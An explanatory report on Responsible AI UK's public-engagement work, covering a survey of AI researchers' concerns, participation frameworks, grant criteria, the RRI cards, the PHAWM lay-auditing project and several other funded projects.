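Several related worries had their own categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could have up to three codes, and some answers about safety or control may have had nothing to do with extinction. But the team combined categories when it reported that nearly 25% of answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and it would have been fairer to do the same for worries about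 advanced AI. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about control or alignment.

The answers are also from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Researchers who believed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). If recent progress has persuaded more researchers that it is inevitable, the share who put these risks first has probably grown.

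O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey in which a team led by Katja Grace asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the probability of outcomes such as human extinction. They argue that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty. They also refer readers to an FAQ in which Grace has responded to questions about the method. The criticism has some force, but neither survey's result refutes the other's, because Grace's measured how likely researchers think a catastrophe is and UCL's measured what worries people most.

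In a 2025 paper, Luye Bao and colleagues found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. That year, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Neither finding shows how researchers rank extinction against other worries.

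### How much power should the public have?

Reema Patel of Elgon Social Research wrote the project's framework and self-assessment workbook to help organisations decide how to involve people in AI. The framework arranges engagement methods from "low power" to "high power" and covers different stages of AI development and use. RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI* traces the idea to two older models.

One is the ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, published in 1969. It has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein's point was that authorities often invite people to take part without giving them any power over the result. The other model comes from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) and has five levels. The project's own activities fit them reasonably well:

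| IAP2 level | What members of the public do | Nearest example in Public Voices in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Receive information | Webtoon about the evidence review |
| Consult | Give views for others to interpret | National survey |
| Involve | Comment as the work develops | People's Advisory Panel |
| Collaborate | Help to design and carry out the work | Community Researchers |
| Empower | Make the decisions | Edinburgh riders' survey and collective |

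A higher level is not always better. A survey gives each person very little power, but it is the only activity here that can show what the country as a whole thinks. The levels also don't show what people have power over. The riders controlled their own survey and campaign but gained no control over the algorithms that set their pay.

### Who has used the results?

The evidence reviewers hoped to see public views cited in policy documents and industry codes of practice. In early 2025, Oman and Cannizzaro's *Re-viewing evidence as call to action* listed work with the Cabinet Office and the Welsh Government only as a possibility. The project presented its findings in Parliament on 26 March 2025, and people from the asylum project spoke there, according to Migrants' Rights Network's *AI Event in Parliament*. It is unclear whether any MP or official acted on what they said.

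Central government made more direct use of the advisory panel. In November 2024, officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology brought it early design ideas for the Digital Centre of Government, which was to oversee technology across the public sector. Designs are easier to change at that stage, but Connected by Data does not report what the panel advised or whether the officials changed anything.

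The clearest example of a changed decision comes from Edinburgh. In March 2025 the city council considered a Conservative motion to restrict or regulate e-bikes, which cited "reckless weaving". The Workers' Observatory sent a deputation to argue that the pressure on riders came from the apps, and the council passed an amended motion. This account comes from Villares, the observatory's secretary, so the deputation may not deserve all the credit. The decision was also more about e-bikes and working conditions than about AI.

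The advisory panel's members wanted others to gain the knowledge and confidence they had gained. Davies links this to Let's Talk AI, a campaign that began in April 2026 and uses webtoons to start local conversations.

Davies also describes a more promising model, which Connected by Data used outside Public Voices in AI. In October 2025, Connected by Data and the Department for Education launched a toolkit that let school classes debate the use of generative AI in education and submit their views online. Davies says the results directly influenced national safety expectations for AI products in schools, including stronger bans on tools that manipulate pupils emotionally or pose as humans. The department was already responsible for the rules and had helped choose the statements for debate, so it had an obvious use for the answers, whereas Public Voices in AI mostly produced its evidence before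 looking for someone to use it.

It is unclear whether any company or AI laboratory has used the surveys or Patel's workbook.

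## How do its funded projects involve people outside universities?

RAi UK usually asks grant applicants to involve people from outside universities, but how much this affects their chances varies from call to call. In the guidance for its largest call, *Keystone Projects* (2023), RAi UK sought teams that would "co-create research with industry and the public". It also ruled out proposals that did not build responsible research and innovation (RRI) and equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) into both the research topic and how the team works.

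But reviewers gave these plans limited weight. RAi UK ranks its criteria as primary, "secondary major" or secondary. For the Keystone Projects, the primary criteria were the quality of the research and its fit with RAi UK's vision and themes. RRI and EDI shared one secondary criterion, ranked equally with the applicant's "advocacy role for RAI UK", and public engagement had no criterion of its own. A team with no RRI plan could expect rejection, but an excellent plan probably helped little more than an adequate one.

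Teams also had very little time to find members of the public and agree a research question with them. They had 15 days to express an interest, and those that RAi UK invited to continue had six weeks to finish a full proposal. This gave an advantage to teams that already had partners. RAi UK required a place for one of its own leaders on each project's advisory board, but not for a member of the public.

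It asked for more in its Skills call, for training materials on responsible AI, and somewhat less in its call for small Collaboration Grants.

| Call | People outside universities | Rank of RRI and EDI |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone Projects, November 2023 | Expected in the consortium, but could not apply for the grant | Secondary |
| Skills, April 2024 | At least one non-academic partner expected | Secondary major |
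| Collaboration Grants, October 2025 | "Strongly encouraged", and could not lead | Secondary |

In the Skills call, RAi UK (2024) told reviewers to look for evidence that partners had helped create the project and for plans to engage under-represented groups. Non-academic co-leads could receive up to 30% of a project's cost, and RAi UK would pay for their time in full where the team justified it. This matters to small charities, which often can't afford to work unpaid. But the scheme had only £500,000 to award, about a twentieth of what the Keystone Projects received.

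RAi UK's *Responsible AI Skills Project Proposal Form* (2024) gave applicants only 200 words each for responsible research and innovation (RRI), for equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI), and for the role of partners, compared with 500 for justifying the budget. Applicants could say more about participants in a three-page project plan.

For its Collaboration Grants, RAi UK (2025) required any team proposing a new toolkit to include a customer or end user as a partner and to test the toolkit in use. This should reduce the number of toolkits that nobody wants. However, a toolkit can also affect people who don't use it. If a police force uses a tool to check its AI, for example, the results affect suspects.

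Members of the public don't seem to have had a say in which projects won funding. RAi UK's *Impact Proposal Form* (2023) describes a panel of academics, industry partners and people from RAi UK's team and wider network, and later calls refer to panels of experts. The Public Voices in AI fund may be a partial exception, because its project had a public advisory panel.

### The RRI and equality cards

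RAi UK encourages the teams it funds to use two decks of cards, which are free online. The RRI deck comes from the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute, which developed it with the TAS Hub. As Responsible AI UK explains in its 2023-24 report, each card combines one item from each of two lists:

- **What to do:** anticipate, reflect, engage or act
- **What to think about:** purpose, product, people or process

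This gives 16 combinations. A card that combines "engage" with "purpose", for example, might lead a team to ask who helped decide what its system is for. Teams can use the cards to review a project, plan activities or start a discussion. The second deck covers equality, diversity and inclusion in a similar way.

Representatives of the funded projects tried both decks at a workshop in Nottingham in May 2024. They spent the afternoon in small groups, comparing their projects' strengths and weaknesses and looking for risks and ways to reduce them. The Keystone Projects had only just started, so their teams could still change their plans fairly easily, while the Impact Accelerator projects were five months old. RAi UK called the event "inspiring and thought-provoking", but did not name any project that changed its work afterwards.

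Researchers on RAKE, another RAi UK project, also tested the cards in industry. They spent four months with the digital services company Kainos, whose delivery managers used the cards in their work with clients for eight weeks. The RAKE team included Virginia Portillo, who co-wrote the paper introducing the cards. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) concludes that RAKE "proves that responsible innovation enhances rather than hinders commercial development". This conclusion is far too strong for a trial at one company, especially as RAi UK gives no survey results.

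The cards probably help researchers ask themselves good questions about the people their work affects, but they do not involve anyone outside the team.

### PHAWM: auditing AI without AI training

PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) is a Keystone Project that aims to let people with no background in AI audit AI systems, alone or in groups. An AI audit is a structured check of how well a system works and whom it might harm. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads the project's 31 researchers from seven universities. Its 28 outside partners include Microsoft, Nokia and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

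The researchers are working on four areas:

- **Health:** systems that predict whether a patient will return to hospital, or identify children with insecure attachment, meaning that they lack a secure emotional bond with a carer
- **Media content:** the fairness of a search engine, and the detection of hate speech on social media
- **Cultural heritage:** generative AI applied to historical collections
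- **Collaborative writing:** generative AI for Wikipedia articles on health in languages with few online resources

Responsible AI UK overstated the novelty of auditing by non-experts when it wrote that auditing had until then been "left solely in the hands of AI experts". In 2020, for example, ordinary Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. But they had no agreed method and no access to the system, and PHAWM could help with both.

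The project is producing a "workbench", which is a set of software tools for auditing, and a methodology that covers who should carry out an audit, when and how. RAi UK has not set out the steps in its annual reports. However, the health workshops dealt with what information auditors need and how to define and measure harm. On that basis, a parent's audit of the attachment system might go like this:

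1. **Learn about the system.** The parent finds out what it predicts, what data it uses and what a school would do with the result.
2. **Choose what to look for.** One concern might be that the system wrongly labels a securely attached child. A possible benefit is that a child who needs help gets it sooner.
3. **Decide how to measure it.** The parent might choose the share of securely attached children whom the system labels wrongly, and compare that share between ethnic groups.
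4. **Test the system.** The parent uses the workbench to check the system's answers for children whose attachment is already known.
5. **Judge the result.** The parent decides whether the number of errors is acceptable and reports this to whoever can change the system or stop using it.

A parent may well be better than an engineer at choosing what an audit should look for and judging what is acceptable. Choosing the measure is harder without training, and that choice can change the audit's result. For example, a system may make few errors overall but many for one group, which an auditor who checks only the overall error rate would miss.

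### What PHAWM's participants changed

Seventeen patients, teachers and parents took part in the health workshops, which lasted three hours. They discussed information and harm, and commented on successive mock-ups of the software. The heritage work involved 96 professionals across six workshops and two evaluation sessions. They explained how they already worked and helped develop realistic situations for an audit.

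Heritage professionals made up 85% of the 113 participants. They may have had no training in AI, but they are more likely to use these systems at work than to have a system make decisions about them. The few patients and parents who took part were closer to the people PHAWM most wants to empower.

Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", because they wanted an audit to cover good outcomes as well as risks. An auditor who records only harms can't tell whether a system does more good than damage. But "event" is also vaguer and gentler, so companies under audit would probably like it too. The switch to "event" is the clearest change that RAi UK attributes to the participants, though the project has kept "harm" in its name.

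By October 2025, the team had released a first version of the workbench and methodology, with open code. It also had papers accepted at three research conferences that year, including EMNLP, a language-technology conference. Another 210 people from the DataLab community had joined an AI auditing group, although they may know more about data than the average patient or parent.

RAi UK has not yet described an audit that led a developer to change a system, which would be the real test of the project. There is still time, because Keystone grants can run until March 2028. The researchers plan to train people to carry out audits and are developing a certification scheme. Certification could matter more than the software, because companies would have a reason to act on these audits if regulators accepted them as evidence of compliance.

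### Four projects compared

Other RAi UK projects have involved very different people, and have given them influence over different things.

| Project | Who took part | How the team reached them | What they could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPAS | UK citizens and police specialists | Public consultations and expert sessions | Guidance on police use of AI |
| Amplify | Speakers of minority languages, mainly in India and South Africa | Community partners and NGOs | Software for speech technology |
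| Computer club | Young refugees and asylum seekers | A club, with charities as partners | Lessons about AI and misinformation |
| ART-I | Artists and other creative workers | Survey and workshops | New artworks about AI |

AIPAS probably consulted the most people, but there is the least evidence of how their views changed the project. Babak Akhgar of Sheffield Hallam University led the project, which produced 12 accountability principles for police AI, step-by-step guidance and an assessment tool. RAi UK describes the public consultations as "large-scale" and says they found "nuanced public support" for police use of AI and clear expectations that forces would use it responsibly. It doesn't say how many people took part or how the team recruited them, and it gives no percentages.

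Those details are particularly important for policing, because a consultation could find broad support and still miss the greater concern that the national survey recorded among Black and Asian people.

Police influence on AIPAS is easier to trace than public influence. The team held sessions with specialists in areas such as counterterrorism and forensics, and the Metropolitan Police's forensic service hosted a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. AIPAS adapted an earlier project on accountability, so some of its principles may be older than the consultations. Five police forces were reviewing the guidance in 2025. If they adopt it, the public may have helped to shape guidance that police use, but RAi UK has not identified any principle that citizens added or changed.

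Amplify gave its participants more practical control. Speech recognition systems usually learn from recordings matched with written transcripts, but many languages have few transcripts, and some have no written form. Simon Robinson's team at Swansea University worked on the UnMute Toolkit, which lets people without technical expertise help build speech tools for these languages.

According to RAi UK, participants' concerns about usability, privacy and control of their data directly affected the toolkit's design. The team also trained communities to run the tools and manage the data themselves. This is the strongest claim of influence among the four projects, because people who run their own system can keep changing it after the researchers leave. But RAi UK doesn't name a feature that participants changed or say how many communities now run a system.

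The computer club was smaller in scope. Reem Talhouk of Northumbria University set it up partly because false information generated by AI disproportionately affects refugees, and partly because young refugees often already help their communities with technology. The researchers first explored how members used AI and media to find information, then designed learning activities with them and tried these out. In some activities, members investigated questions together with little direction from a teacher.

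RAi UK says the project "transformed vulnerability into agency", but gives no attendance figures or test results to support this. The members did help to shape the lessons, which may reach other children because the Guardian Foundation was interested in using them in NewsWise, its programme on news for schools.

For the ART-I project, Liz Dowthwaite's team at Nottingham collected 36 responses from artists and creative workers. The respondents were torn over several questions, such as whether AI is a tool or a partner and whether it will assist artists or replace them. The team used their answers to help create artworks for an exhibition at several places in Nottingham. RAi UK's 2025 report still described the exhibition as a future event. The respondents could influence what visitors would see and perhaps how visitors thought about AI. They had no influence over an AI system, which was not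 an aim of the project.

### Schools and legal advice

The computer club was one of six Skills projects. Four of the others were for schools, where RAi UK had found "clear gaps", as Ramchurn put it in University of Southampton's *Funding to improve AI skills among schoolchildren and underserved communities* (2024). They produced or planned:

- an A-to-Z picture book for primary pupils and a large role-playing game for older children and adults
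- materials on generative AI that secondary pupils helped to create, using invented characters and cartoons
- activities for art lessons, designed with teachers, that need no specialist equipment
- a handbook on teaching AI literacy, which went to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025

Teachers had considerable influence over the handbook project. Six of them, from various subjects, worked with Judy Robertson's team at the University of Edinburgh to create classroom materials, and about 200 attended training. The handbook includes a draft AI curriculum for Scotland. It was sent to every school, though some copies will have gone unread.

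The sixth project produced eight free online courses on generative AI and the law. Francine Ryan's team at the Open University planned them in three workshops with people from education, legal practice and advice services, and worked with Citizens Advice and three law firms. The courses had more than 56,000 views by late 2025. RAi UK treats this as a sign of urgent demand, and it may be, but one learner can account for many views and RAi UK does not say how many people finished a course.

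### Does involvement come too late?

Critics of participatory AI argue that researchers and companies often make the main decisions before consulting people, and then leave them little to decide. RAi UK's projects are open to this criticism. PHAWM's researchers had decided on auditing before they met the patients, and Talhouk's team chose misinformation as its topic before the club opened. The idea for ART-I appears to have come from a June 2024 sandpit attended by 27 researchers. Amplify's toolkit came from an earlier project, and the team launched it in January 2024, less than two months after the RAi UK grant began.

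Much of this follows from how research funding works. A team has to define a problem to win a grant, and usually can't pay participants until it has won one. Amplify and AIPAS were also Impact Accelerator projects, so they were bound to start from existing research.

Late involvement can still be worthwhile. Many AI systems are already in use, so people who want to change them have to start late. An audit suits this because people can repeat it whenever a developer updates the system. It gives them real power only if someone has to respond, which is why PHAWM's work on certification is important. Late involvement can also leave participants with a tool or skill, as in Amplify and the computer club, and they may gain more from that than from a vote on a researcher's plans. This argument is persuasive for Amplify if communities do run the software. It is less persuasive for the refugees, who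 may be better at spotting false information but have no more power over the companies whose systems help to produce it.

Participation also has limits that starting earlier would not remove, because people who volunteer for a three-hour workshop are unlikely to be typical. In another RAi UK project, Stuart Reeves of Nottingham and his Swedish partners filmed how people behaved around delivery robots and driverless shuttles in public places. The people they filmed had no say in the research, but they included passers-by who would not have signed up for a workshop.

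The best time to give people more influence is before a team writes its main proposal. RAi UK's Collaboration Grants could help with this. RAi UK encouraged applicants to "co-develop ideas and plans" for future work with their partners, and grants of up to £20,000 could pay for travel and meetings. But charities and community groups could not lead a bid, so they needed a researcher to invite them.
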